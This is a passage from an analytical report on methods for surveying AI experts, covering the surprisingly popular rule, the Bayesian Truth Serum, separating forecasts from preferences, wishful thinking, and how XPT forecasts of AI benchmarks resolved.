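The model behind the Philadelphia column has two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 95% of people would say yes. Since it is not, 67% do. Respondents know both of these figures but not which world they live in, so they predict something in between. Someone who says yes thinks there is a two-thirds chance of being right and therefore predicts

2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 67% ≈ 86%

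Someone who says no gives "yes" only a one-in-six chance of being right and, by the same calculation, predicts that 71% will say yes. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) states the general result as an inequality, which for Philadelphia is 67% < 71% < 86% < 95%. All predictions lie between the shares for the two worlds, and the actual share is at one end, so in a large sample the correct answer must receive more votes than people predict on average.

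The same reasoning could help the engineer who had a reason to hide an unpublished result under reciprocal scoring. Suppose 20 of 100 forecasters have seen the result and think an AI system will probably pass a test next year. The other 80 think it will fail, and expect only 5% of the group to disagree with them. The 20 expect 15% of the group to say "pass", because they know that few people have seen the result. The average prediction for "pass" is then

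0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7%

The actual share is 20%, so "pass" is the surprisingly popular answer even though most of the group said "fail". The engineers could give their own belief in one answer and allow for their colleagues' ignorance in the other, so nobody had to hide anything.

The method's main attraction for AI surveys is that it works even when the correct answer can't be checked. Prelec and colleagues point out that prediction markets also let informed people outweigh a majority, but traders get paid only when somebody can settle the question. Organisers could ask respondents for their own view and a prediction of colleagues' views on what a policy would have achieved, or on the long-run effects of HLMI. In theory, the method selects the answer that best fits the respondents' evidence, but that answer may still be false. Prelec and colleagues suggest making this clear by asking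 what is more likely "given current evidence".

Some AI questions have more than two answers, such as which of several abilities machines will master first. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method to rankings. Asking people to predict how many others will give each possible ranking quickly becomes impractical, since ten milestones can come in more than 3.6 million orders. The paper therefore combines votes and predictions that cover only part of the ranking.

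### Tests on capitals, artworks and skin lesions

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items. Three groups each answered questions about the 50 US state capitals, and another group answered 80 general knowledge questions. Dermatologists judged whether the skin lesions in 80 pictures were malignant, and a group of art professionals and a group of laypeople each judged the prices of 90 artworks. Overall, the surprisingly popular answer was wrong 21.3% less often than the majority answer, so for every 100 items the majority got wrong, the rule got about 79 wrong.

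In the studies that measured confidence, the rule made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than votes weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average, but chance could explain that difference.

The rule made 48% fewer errors than the majority on state capitals, but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. On 81% of the general knowledge questions, people predicted a split between 40/60 and 60/40, compared with 22% of items in the other studies. If everyone predicts 50%, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority answer. Many respondents in the general knowledge study probably had little idea what others would say, so their predictions added little.

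When professionals judge the price of artworks, individually reasonable guesses can produce a wrong majority. Most artworks are cheap, so a professional who doesn't recognise a piece has good reason to guess that it costs less than $30,000. For a work priced at $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Every respondent had used the same knowledge about typical prices, so the vote count included that knowledge once for each person. The surprisingly popular rule needed about 25% of the votes to classify a work as "expensive".

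AI forecasters may share habits of this kind, such as assuming that a new technology will arrive later than its promoters say. But every question in these experiments had an answer people could look up, and some respondents already knew the answers to the easier ones. No ESPAI respondent knows the date of HLMI the way some people know the capital of Pennsylvania. The closest equivalent would be a respondent with better evidence than the others, like the engineer.

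### Rewarding both answers

Respondents who learn how the rule works can manipulate it. Someone who wants "AI is likely to cause a catastrophe" to win could predict that almost nobody will say so, which makes the actual support look surprisingly high. If 10 people out of 100 predict 0% when they really expect 50%, they lower the average prediction by five percentage points, which could easily decide a close question.

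Prelec and colleagues recommend discouraging this with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Prelec had developed earlier. It pays people for both answers:

score = ln(xₖ / yₖ) + α × Σⱼ xⱼ ln(pⱼ / xⱼ)

In this formula, k is the answer the respondent gave, xₖ is the share of people who gave it, and yₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The first term is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted. In the second term, pⱼ is the share that the respondent predicted for answer j, and the sum covers all possible answers. That term is zero if the predictions are exactly right and negative otherwise. The organiser chooses α, a positive number that sets how much the predictions count.

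In the Philadelphia example with α set to 1, someone who says yes scores about −0.3 and someone who says no scores about 0.6. People have to answer before they know which opinion will be surprisingly popular, so claiming an unusual one isn't a reliable way to score higher. If they reason as the model assumes, they expect their own opinion to be the surprisingly popular one. Someone who says yes expects 86% of people to say yes and the average prediction for yes to be 84%. Someone who says no expects 29% to say no and the average prediction for no to be 18%. People treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so those who don't hold an opinion will tend to underestimate how common it is.

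The first term therefore makes it best to give one's real answer, and the second makes it best to give an honest prediction. Reciprocal scoring rewards only the prediction, so respondents have no direct incentive to state a belief that differs from it. Under the truth serum, honesty is the best strategy only if the other respondents are also honest and start from the same background knowledge. A group that agreed in advance to give false answers could still gain. Most respondents would also have to trust the organiser that honesty is the best strategy, because few will work through the formula.

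### Adjusting an average forecast

Votes suit yes-or-no questions, while ESPAI and LEAP mostly collect years and probabilities. A related method, called pivoting, moves the average of people's own forecasts away from what they predicted that average would be. If A is the average forecast and P is the average prediction of A, the adjusted forecast is

A + (A − P)

Suppose all the forecasters have seen a published date of 2047 for HLMI, and their own separate research points to 2035 on average. They give both sources equal weight, so their forecasts average 2041. To predict what others will say, forecasters can use the published date, which everyone has seen, but they have to guess what other people's research shows. Their best guess is that it points to the date they now believe themselves, which on average is 2041. They therefore expect the others to answer halfway between 2047 and 2041,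 in 2044. The adjusted forecast is

2041 + (2041 − 2044) = 2038

The ordinary average gives the published date half the weight, although that date is only one piece of evidence and the separate research comes from many people. The adjustment reduces that weight and moves the forecast towards 2035. An organiser who knew that the forecasters gave their own research half the weight could double the adjustment and reach 2035 exactly, but in practice nobody knows that weight.

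The adjustment helps only if the private research is right on average. If the forecasters all work at companies excited by their own latest results, shared enthusiasm may skew their research toward 2035 when the published date is closer to the truth. The adjustment would then make the forecast worse.

The results of Dreksler and colleagues show how easily it can go wrong. Using medians instead of averages, the researchers' own forecast for AI experience by 2034 was 25% and their guess about colleagues was 50%. Pivoting turns this into

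25% + (25% − 50%) = 0%

In the format that asked for years, the forecast and the guess about colleagues were both 2050, so pivoting changes nothing. An organiser who used the other format would adjust the forecast to 0% and conclude that AI experience by 2034 is impossible. If many people guessed 50% because it is the middle of the scale, that adjustment reflects their uncertainty about colleagues' views rather than any information about AI.

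A reader of Bensinger's results suggested another way to separate personal evidence from shared opinion. Respondents would give two forecasts, the first based only on their own reasoning and the second also taking account of what other people think. In the HLMI example, the organiser could average the first forecasts and get 2035 without any formula. But people may find it hard to work out what they would believe if they had never heard anyone else's opinion.

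### When a surprising minority is wrong

The rule chose "pass" over the majority's answer because 20 of the 100 forecasters had seen the engineers' result. If only three had seen it, "pass" would receive 3% of the votes. The other 97 would still predict 5% and the three would predict 15%, so the average prediction would be about 5.3%. "Pass" would then be less popular than predicted, and the rule would give the same answer as the majority. "Pass" can win only if the informed group is larger than the number of dissenters people already expect. This seriously limits the method for questions about AI, where only a few employees of one company may have the best evidence.

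The rule can stop a majority from counting shared evidence too many times, but it can't supply evidence that nobody has. If all the forecasters have read the same misleading paper and have no reason to doubt it, there is no informed minority to find. They all say "fail", perhaps expecting a few people to disagree, so "fail" becomes the surprisingly popular answer.

The method also can't distinguish people who know more from people who just hold unusual views. Suppose the 20 forecasters who said "pass" had seen no unpublished result and were enthusiasts who knew that most of their colleagues disagreed. The votes and predictions would be the same, so "pass" would still win. Prelec and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that people start from the same background knowledge and reason correctly from it. Researchers who disagree about AI often differ in their basic assumptions, so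 a stubborn minority's view could look like hidden expertise.

Asking people to explain their answers would help tell these cases apart. An organiser could look for reasons that other respondents hadn't considered, and show them to the majority to see whether anyone changes their mind. That takes more work than applying a formula, but the organiser can at least use a surprising result to decide where to look.

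### Applying the rule to the NLP survey

Michael and colleagues collected both of the answers that the surprisingly popular rule needs, though they did not design their survey for it. For most statements, the rule gives the same result as the majority. It gives the opposite result for three statements, where most respondents disagreed but more agreed than respondents had predicted.

| Statement (shortened) | Average prediction | Actual agreement | Majority | Surprisingly popular answer |
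|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most research on open-ended language generation is on the wrong track | 37% | 41% | Disagree | Agree |
| Most research on interpreting black-box models is on the wrong track | 35% | 42% | Disagree | Agree |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 35% | 41% | Disagree | Agree |

These gaps of four to seven percentage points are too small to rely on. Respondents chose from ranges 20 points wide, so the true average prediction could be up to ten points higher or lower than the published figure. On regulation, 31% of respondents chose the 0–20% range, which was counted as 10%. If they had 18% in mind, the average prediction would rise from 35% to about 37.5%. Asking for an exact percentage would avoid this problem.

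Even a large gap wouldn't show that governments should regulate NLP, because that is a question of preference. A person who knows every relevant fact might still oppose regulation because of their values. There is no fact, like Harrisburg being the capital of Pennsylvania, that the minority knows and the majority has missed. If support is surprisingly high, supporters could have thought harder about the subject, or they could just not voice their views at conferences. The result is still useful to someone planning a campaign or a policy, because they may have more allies than they expected.

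The two statements about research are not much easier to check. Some respondents objected that "on the wrong track" could mean asking the wrong questions or finding the wrong solutions. Anyone judging which side was right would first have to choose a meaning, and the answer might depend on which one they chose.

The rule adds almost nothing on the AI statements that matter most here. Agreement that AI could cause a catastrophe was one percentage point below the prediction, and agreement that AGI should be a priority was two points above it. The rule therefore supports the majority view on both, but differences this small could come from rounding or chance. Agreement about progress towards AGI matched the prediction, so the rule favors neither answer.

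On scaling, the rule strongly supports the majority, since 83% rejected the statement and respondents had predicted that only 53% would. The statement is at least a claim about what technology can do. But Michael and colleagues note that leading systems since the survey have combined larger scale with new techniques such as Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to train a model. The success of these systems therefore doesn't show whether the methods of 2022 would have been enough.

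Three other statements make predictions that time can settle more easily.

| Prediction (shortened) | Average prediction of agreement | Actual agreement | Can be checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 will draw on linguistics or cognitive science from the last 50 years | 42% | 61% | 2030 |
| NLP funding and jobs will fall by at least half within ten years | 38% | 30% | 2032 |
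| Industry will produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years | 64% | 86% | 2032 |

In all three cases, the surprisingly popular answer is also the majority answer, so the results will show whether researchers were right but not whether the rule is better than counting votes.

A majority of respondents agreed with the prediction for 2030, but on average respondents expected a majority to disagree. The result surprised Michael and colleagues, because even the most-cited systems in 2022 didn't seem to meet the description. If none of the five most-cited systems meets it in 2030, respondents' expectations about their colleagues' answers will have predicted the outcome better than their own views did. But a single question can't establish a general pattern, and people may disagree about what counts as drawing on linguistics.

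A proper test for AI would need many yes-or-no questions that resolve soon, with both answers from every respondent. It would also need questions where some people are likely to have better information, such as what the next models will be able to do. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, the majority was right 86% of the time, which left the rule little room to do better. With 30 respondents and 50 questions, the rule's advantage was statistically significant in only 40% of the simulated studies. LEAP includes 60 or 70 questions a year, but many require numerical answers or take years to resolve. It has far more than 30 experts, which would help, but it would probably need to add a set of short-term yes-or-no questions.

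## Asking what experts want, and whether wishes colour forecasts

Whether governments should regulate AI depends on what people value as well as on what will happen, so no scoring rule or surprisingly popular answer can settle it. A legislator considering a licensing law for AI companies needs forecasts of how much harm the law might prevent and how much it might slow growth. The legislator also needs to know how much growth people would give up to prevent that harm, which only a preference question can reveal.

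Two researchers might both expect AI to put a tenth of workers out of a job by 2035 and to produce better treatments for most diseases, but disagree sharply about whether the treatments are worth the job losses. A survey that asked only for forecasts would miss this disagreement, and new evidence about AI might not resolve it.

On matters of value, an AI researcher's opinion counts for no more than anyone else's, but researchers often know which policies would work, and their values influence what they agree to build. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticise ESPAI for treating researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and argue that its questions hide how varied and uncertain their opinions are. The second criticism is partly unfair. Probabilities can't show what researchers want done, but Grace and colleagues do publish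 the spread of answers, and 64% of their respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad long-run outcomes.

O'Donovan's team emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys, or 4.3% of those invited. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. Only one in four respondents thought AI companies should be free to train their models on any publicly available text or images. Among academics, 47% wanted companies to get explicit permission from the creator, as did 43% of industry researchers. Two-thirds of all respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be accountable for their real-world effects. A legislator could use these results directly, and could not have inferred them from a forecast of when HLMI will arrive.

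### How fast researchers want AI to progress

One of ESPAI's few preference questions is about the best pace of global AI progress over the next five years, and respondents were divided on it in 2023.

| Preferred pace | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Slower progress was preferred by 34.7% and faster progress by 38.4%. About 80% chose the current speed or a moderate change from it. The "current speed" meant the speed in 2023, so if progress has since sped up, someone who was content then might now choose "somewhat slower" without having changed their mind.

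Researchers agreed much more about safety research, which 70% of 1,329 respondents wanted society to prioritise more. Half of the respondents saw an extra example of safety research, about reducing bias in AI decisions, but their answers did not differ significantly from the others' (p = 0.56).

Seventy percent of respondents wanted more safety research, while 34.7% of those in a second group preferred slower progress. If the two groups held similar views, at least 35% of researchers wanted more safety research but did not want slower progress.

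The same survey's median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, might seem hard to reconcile with these answers. Few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. But the size of a risk doesn't determine whether slowing down is worthwhile. Let p be the risk at the current pace and q the risk at a slower one. If L is the loss from a catastrophe and c is the cost of waiting longer for AI's benefits, slowing down is better when

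(p − q) × L > c

An expert who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% whether progress is fast or slow has no reason to slow down, however bad the catastrophe would be. A second expert also says 5% but thinks slower progress would reduce the risk to 3%, and so should prefer to slow down if the catastrophe is more than 50 times as bad as the delay. A third puts the risk at only 1% but thinks slower progress would halve it, and so should prefer to slow down if the catastrophe is more than 200 times as bad as the delay. Many people would say extinction is far worse than that, so the third expert could easily be more in favour of slowing down than the first.

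Researchers who see a substantial risk and still want faster progress probably doubt that slowing down would help much, or think that delay would do a lot of harm. ESPAI didn't ask which, but an own-forecast question about how much a slower pace would reduce the risk would separate these views.

Respondents also distinguished between the importance of a problem and the value of working on it now. Grace and colleagues showed some of them an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Of these respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than the others.

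### One country or company acting alone

ESPAI told respondents to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally". This removes a common objection to slowing down, that less careful rivals would take the lead. It also means that a government can't infer from the 34.7% whether researchers would support a slowdown in their own country alone.

Consider an expert who rates possible futures from 0 to 10. The expert gives 8 to a future in which every country slows down, 5 to one in which nobody does, and 3 to one in which only the expert's own country does. On ESPAI's question this person answers "slower". If the question is whether their country should slow down first, the answer depends on the chance, r, that the others would follow. Slowing down first is better if

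8r + 3(1 − r) > 5

which is true when r is above 40%. An expert who thinks the others have a 20% chance of following should therefore oppose the policy, despite wanting its global version. A survey about national policy would partly measure forecasts of what foreign governments will do.

The answers could differ by more than this. Someone who would like the whole world to slow down might want their own country to speed up in the meantime, so that it has more influence over any agreement. Others might want their country to slow down alone, either to set an example or because they think its projects are the most dangerous. A single company slowing down would have a smaller effect on global progress, and its employees would also have their jobs to consider. AI Impacts could ask a random third of its respondents about the world, another third about their country and the rest about a single company.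 I would be surprised if all three versions produced the same answer, and the differences would show how much of the support for slowing down depends on others doing the same.

### Questions that mix belief and value

Some questions ask for a forecast and a value judgment at once. In ESPAI, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves over the next thirty years. 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses, and 71% did for AI worsening economic inequality. The percentages are similar, but perhaps for different reasons, since a respondent may think an engineered plague unlikely but terrible, and growing inequality less terrible but almost certain. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find a scenario concerning because it is "especially disastrous, or especially likely, or both", and that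 the answers can't show which. People may also consider whether anyone can do anything about a scenario.

The item on inequality could become two questions:

| Type | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original, shortened | How much concern does AI worsening economic inequality deserve in the next thirty years? |
| Own forecast | What is the probability that in 2056 the richest 1% of people in your country will own at least half of its wealth? |
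| Preference | If the richest 1% owned half of your country's wealth in 2056, how good or bad would that be, from −10 to +10? |

One person might answer 80% and −2, and another 20% and −8. Multiplying the two numbers gives −1.6 for both, so both might have chosen "substantial concern" on the original item, even though the first thinks a mildly bad outcome is likely and the second sees a small chance of a very bad one. The new forecast question doesn't mention AI, because statisticians can measure wealth but can't easily say how much of its distribution is due to AI. An organiser could bring AI back in by asking for the probability under slow and rapid AI progress, as LEAP did for catastrophes.

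In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked respondents to rate how likely a development was within ten years and then, separately, how positive or negative it would be if it came true.

Wave 8 of LEAP, in 2026, asked a question that mixed forecasts with value judgements. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public predict that AI will have a somewhat or very positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The 15.5-point gap between experts and the public could arise because the two groups expect different futures, or because they would judge the same future differently.

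Answers about particular abilities help a little. Among experts, 72.7% think AI will make people better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% of the public. For making difficult decisions, the figures are 58.3% and 36.9%. The two groups evidently expect different things. But 68.4% of experts also think AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, about the same as the public (66.7%) and more than superforecasters (50.9%). Since 57.5% of experts predict a positive effect overall, at least a quarter of them must expect both worse relationships and a positive overall effect. They think something else matters more, but the survey doesn't show what it is or whether the public would agree.

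O'Donovan's survey has a similar question about AI's benefits and risks. Among researchers, 87% said that the benefits are greater or that the two are balanced, and 9% said that the risks are greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the corresponding figures were 57% and 28%. The 87% includes everyone who thought the benefits and risks were equal, so it does not show that 87% were enthusiastic.

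When a question asks about feelings, it is even harder to separate what people expect from what they want. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. In that survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally. A year earlier 50% were more concerned. The newer figure has a margin of error of 1.8 points, and the older one has its own, so opinion may not have changed. Even a clear rise wouldn't show whether people had come to think harm more likely or had started to mind it more. Questions like this are useful to a politician gauging the public mood, but not to someone trying to forecast AI's effects.

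### The biggest worry and a list of worries

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to describe their biggest worry about AI in their own words. The team sorted 3,718 answers into categories. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk made up 3.4% of answers, and the team concludes that public debate gives it too much prominence.

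This question can't establish that conclusion, because respondents could name only one worry. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance, like the median respondent to ESPAI, may well worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The categories also split up related fears. Alignment and control had 4.0%, advanced AI 2.0%, unspecified safety fears 1.6% and human disempowerment 1.0%. Adding these to existential risk gives 12%, which is still a minority and is too high if some answers fell into more than one category. The results show that extinction is not what most researchers think of first, but not that most consider it negligible.

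The format matters at least as much when comparing researchers with the public. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 and found that 64% feared job losses caused by AI and 56% feared becoming dependent on it for thinking. The 64% can't be compared directly with the 7.1% of researchers who named jobs, because the researchers had to write down a single worry, while the Americans could report several.

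Anthropic also asked Americans about their hopes for AI. 48% put curing diseases such as cancer in their top three, and 36% put helping people with disabilities there. This is closer to a pure preference question than most items about AI, though some people may have left out things they want but don't think AI can provide.

### Do people expect what they hope for?

Asking people separately what they want and what they expect is useful only if they can keep their wishes out of their forecasts. If they can't, their forecasts would partly reflect their preferences. Graefe notes in *Asking voters who they think will win* (2014) that voters tend to predict a win for their preferred candidate, which makes their individual forecasts less accurate.

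Pooled expectations have usually predicted elections well in spite of this, partly because supporters of different candidates err in opposite directions. Imagine that 52% of voters support candidate A and 48% support B, and that 80% of each side expect their own candidate to win. The share expecting A to win is then

0.52 × 80% + 0.48 × 20% = 51.2%

Most voters have predicted that their preferred candidate would win, yet the majority still picks the winner correctly. Graefe adds that expectation surveys include undecided people and non-voters, who are less partisan and so less prone to wishful thinking.

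AI forecasts may lack this protection. If half of a panel hopes for an outcome and half hopes against it, and everyone shifts their estimate by five percentage points towards their wishes, the average doesn't move. If 90% hope for it, the average rises by four points. ESPAI's respondents were split almost evenly between wanting faster and slower progress, so the resulting errors would largely cancel out. But less than 1% of the researchers in O'Donovan's survey thought that AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the British public. Most researchers probably have similar hopes when they forecast AI's benefits.

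Voters may expect their own candidate to win because of wishful thinking, or because their friends vote the same way and they take that as evidence. Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, therefore studied how beliefs change. Before the 2016 US election, 900 people said whom they wanted to win and whom they expected to win, then saw new evidence and gave their expectation again. Someone who wanted Donald Trump to win but expected Hillary Clinton to do so would find evidence of a Trump victory welcome but surprising. Such cases help separate wishful thinking from the habit of favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs. People changed their beliefs more when the evidence pointed to the result they wanted, whether or not it matched what they had expected.

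*Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* describes a laboratory task in which researchers controlled what people had reason to want. The 84 participants watched televisions and telephones appear and judged whether they were in a television factory or a telephone factory. The television factory was desirable for some participants and undesirable for others. Participants said they were in the desirable factory 53.7% of the time, significantly more often than they really were. They also looked at fewer items before reaching that conclusion and needed less of the evidence to support it. Dividing the reported test statistic by the square root of the number of participants gives an effect of 3.42/√84, or about 0.37 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small to medium.

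A bias of that size couldn't explain the largest differences in AI surveys, such as the 69-year gap between ESPAI's forecasts for HLMI and FAOL. The bias might be larger for AI, where the evidence is vaguer and people have careers at stake. It might be smaller among people who forecast often and see their scores.

Other experiments have found no such bias. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* tests the well-known claim that people think misfortunes are less likely to happen to them than to others. The researchers used a method meant to avoid the flaws of the standard one and found no effect in a hypothetical scenario. They consider the evidence for this kind of optimism greatly exaggerated. They also discuss the opposite bias, in which people judge an outcome more likely because it is worse. In an earlier experiment, participants estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter would pick a bad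 apple at random. They gave higher estimates when the bad apples were fatally poisonous than when they were sour.

Hoping that humanity survives could lower AI researchers' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, and fear of extinction could raise them. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, so a critic can't assume that the estimates are too low because researchers like their work, or too high because extinction frightens them.

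### When benefits look safe and risks look useless

Experts outside AI also tend to expect what they find desirable. In *What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?*, experts rated scenarios for desirability and probability. The ratings correlated at 0.33 for the present and 0.43 for the future, so desirability accounts for about 11% and 18% of the variation in the probability ratings. But this may be sound reasoning. If employers and staff both want more flexible hours, that is a good reason to expect them. The same is true of some uses of AI, because companies invest in products they think people will want.

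Brauner and colleagues looked for such patterns in opinions about AI. In early 2023, 119 academic AI experts and about 1,100 members of the German public each rated 15 scenarios drawn at random from a list of 71. On average, the experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The table shows how strongly people's average ratings were correlated.

| Ratings compared | Experts | Public |
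|---|---|---|
| Risk and benefit | −0.30 | −0.64 |
| Likelihood and benefit | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Likelihood and overall value | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood and risk | 0.14 | 0.21 |

In both groups, people who saw more benefit saw less risk, and the pattern was much stronger among the public. In reality, risk and benefit often increase together. For example, an AI system that can design medicines may also be able to design poisons. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) attributes the inverse pattern to the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people who view something as beneficial also judge it to be less risky. Such a shortcut is plausible here because the median member of the public finished the survey in 9.8 minutes, less than eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings.

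Wishful thinking should appear in the third row as a link between how likely people find AI developments and how much they would welcome them. The experts' answers show this link, but the public's show almost none. The public even rated some outcomes that people usually dread, such as AI destroying humanity or escaping human control, as more likely than the experts did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally believe what they want to.

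Even among the experts, some of the correlation could come from the random selection of scenarios rather than from wishful thinking. An expert who happened to receive several scenarios about better healthcare, which experts consider both likely and good, would have a high average for likelihood and for value, while one who received scenarios about the end of humanity would have a low average for both. The researchers could remove this effect by comparing each rating with the average rating for the same scenario.

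### Finding out which causes which

Optimism about AI could lead experts to support it, or their support could make them optimistic. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of researchers agree that AGI is inevitable, and that these researchers are much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They may reason that if AGI is coming anyway, people should have its benefits soon. Or they may have already wanted fast progress and find it comforting to think that nobody could stop it. Something else, such as working on the most impressive systems, might also lead people to both opinions. Researchers who think AGI is inevitable were also more likely than those who reject inevitability to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), so they are not simply optimists.

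*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a comparison by Anthropic, raises the same problem. It reports that 91% of the company's responding staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could take over at least four-fifths of their present work by then. A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults. When the researchers put people's answers into an economic model, the median forecast for US growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public.

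Anthropic's staff have reason to hope that AI succeeds, since their income and reputation depend on it. But people who already expected rapid progress were also more likely to take a job there, and staff have more experience of what AI can do. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff and 26% of US adults say that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. The researchers favour this explanation, and one of their results fits it better than wishful thinking. People who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and this link is about equally strong among staff and US adults. If staff were only predicting what they wanted, they would have little reason to predict higher unemployment too. Still, the company was studying its own employees, and none of these comparisons rules out that hope makes the forecasts somewhat bolder.

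An experiment could test whether wishes colour forecasts by giving people a wish at random. Forecasters would estimate the chance that an AI system passes a certain test within a year. A random half would receive a $100 bonus if the system passes, and the others would receive the same bonus if it fails. All of them would see the same evidence and be rewarded for accuracy. Because chance decided who hopes for what, a higher average estimate in the first group would show that hope had raised it. The experiment should exclude anyone who works on the system, since they might be able to influence the result.

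Cautious people may use their forecasts as insurance. Somebody who loses the bonus if the system fails can predict failure, so that they at least earn the accuracy reward if it does. This would push estimates away from people's hopes and could hide wishful thinking. The organiser can avoid this by tossing a coin at the end to decide whether each person receives only the bonus or only the accuracy reward.

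Testing the reverse, whether expectations shape preferences, needs a different experiment. A random half of a group of researchers would read strong evidence that AGI will arrive soon, and then everyone would say what pace of progress they prefer. If those who read the evidence preferred faster progress than the rest, their expectations would be shaping their preferences. A similar experiment could test the affect heuristic. A random half of the respondents would read about a new benefit of an AI system, with no information about its dangers. If they then gave lower estimates of the danger than the others, reading about the benefit would have caused the difference.

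## What resolved AI forecasts show about the designs

Some AI forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened. The largest set comes from the XPT, whose participants entered their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. That was a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### What the XPT's participants missed

Four of the 38 XPT questions with known answers are about what AI systems could do. Three of these are about scores on the benchmarks MATH (contest problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is about winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability each group had given to the actual results.

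| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A low probability for something that happens isn't always a mistake, since one in ten events with a 10% chance should happen. But all four of these outcomes happened. If they had been independent, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. They weren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores together. The four misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones, since someone who underestimated language models in 2022 was bound to miss several of these questions at once.

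Forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Moving every forecast towards faster progress to correct for the errors on AI would have made these climate forecasts worse. The superforecasters came closer on both climate questions and the experts on all four AI questions. Over all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be chance.

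The participants' pooled forecasts, taken as the median, were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals did far better than a sample of the educated public, but failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The pooled forecasts may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but were not better than the trend rule. Both rules were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

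### Did good predictors of people predict events?

XPT participants also predicted one another's forecasts, so the tournament could show whether people who predict their peers well also forecast events well. The institute's summary of the 38 questions doesn't include this comparison, but it bears on the earlier question of why the participants who predicted their peers best gave lower estimates of the risks. If the reason was better general judgment, people with accurate short-run forecasts should also have given lower estimates. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero.

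That removes one reason to trust the low estimates more, without giving any reason to trust the high ones. People who are better at predicting their peers may still be better at predicting events, even if neither skill is related to worry about AI. The institute could test this directly by correlating each person's scores on the two skills.

Another XPT question, which resolves in 2030, asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for writing about superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. This is almost an expected-consensus question with a panel of one. One person's verdict is easy to check, but it depends on that person's standards far more than a majority verdict from LEAP's panel would depend on any one member's.

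### Forecasts for one year ahead

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist, had commissioned forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores before the XPT began. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he recalls that the true scores in the first year fell far into the upper tail of the forecasters' distributions. Steinhardt and the experts he talked to had also underestimated progress. In July 2022 he registered his own forecasts for the following summer. The true MATH score fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU score at his 66th, both near the middle of his distributions.

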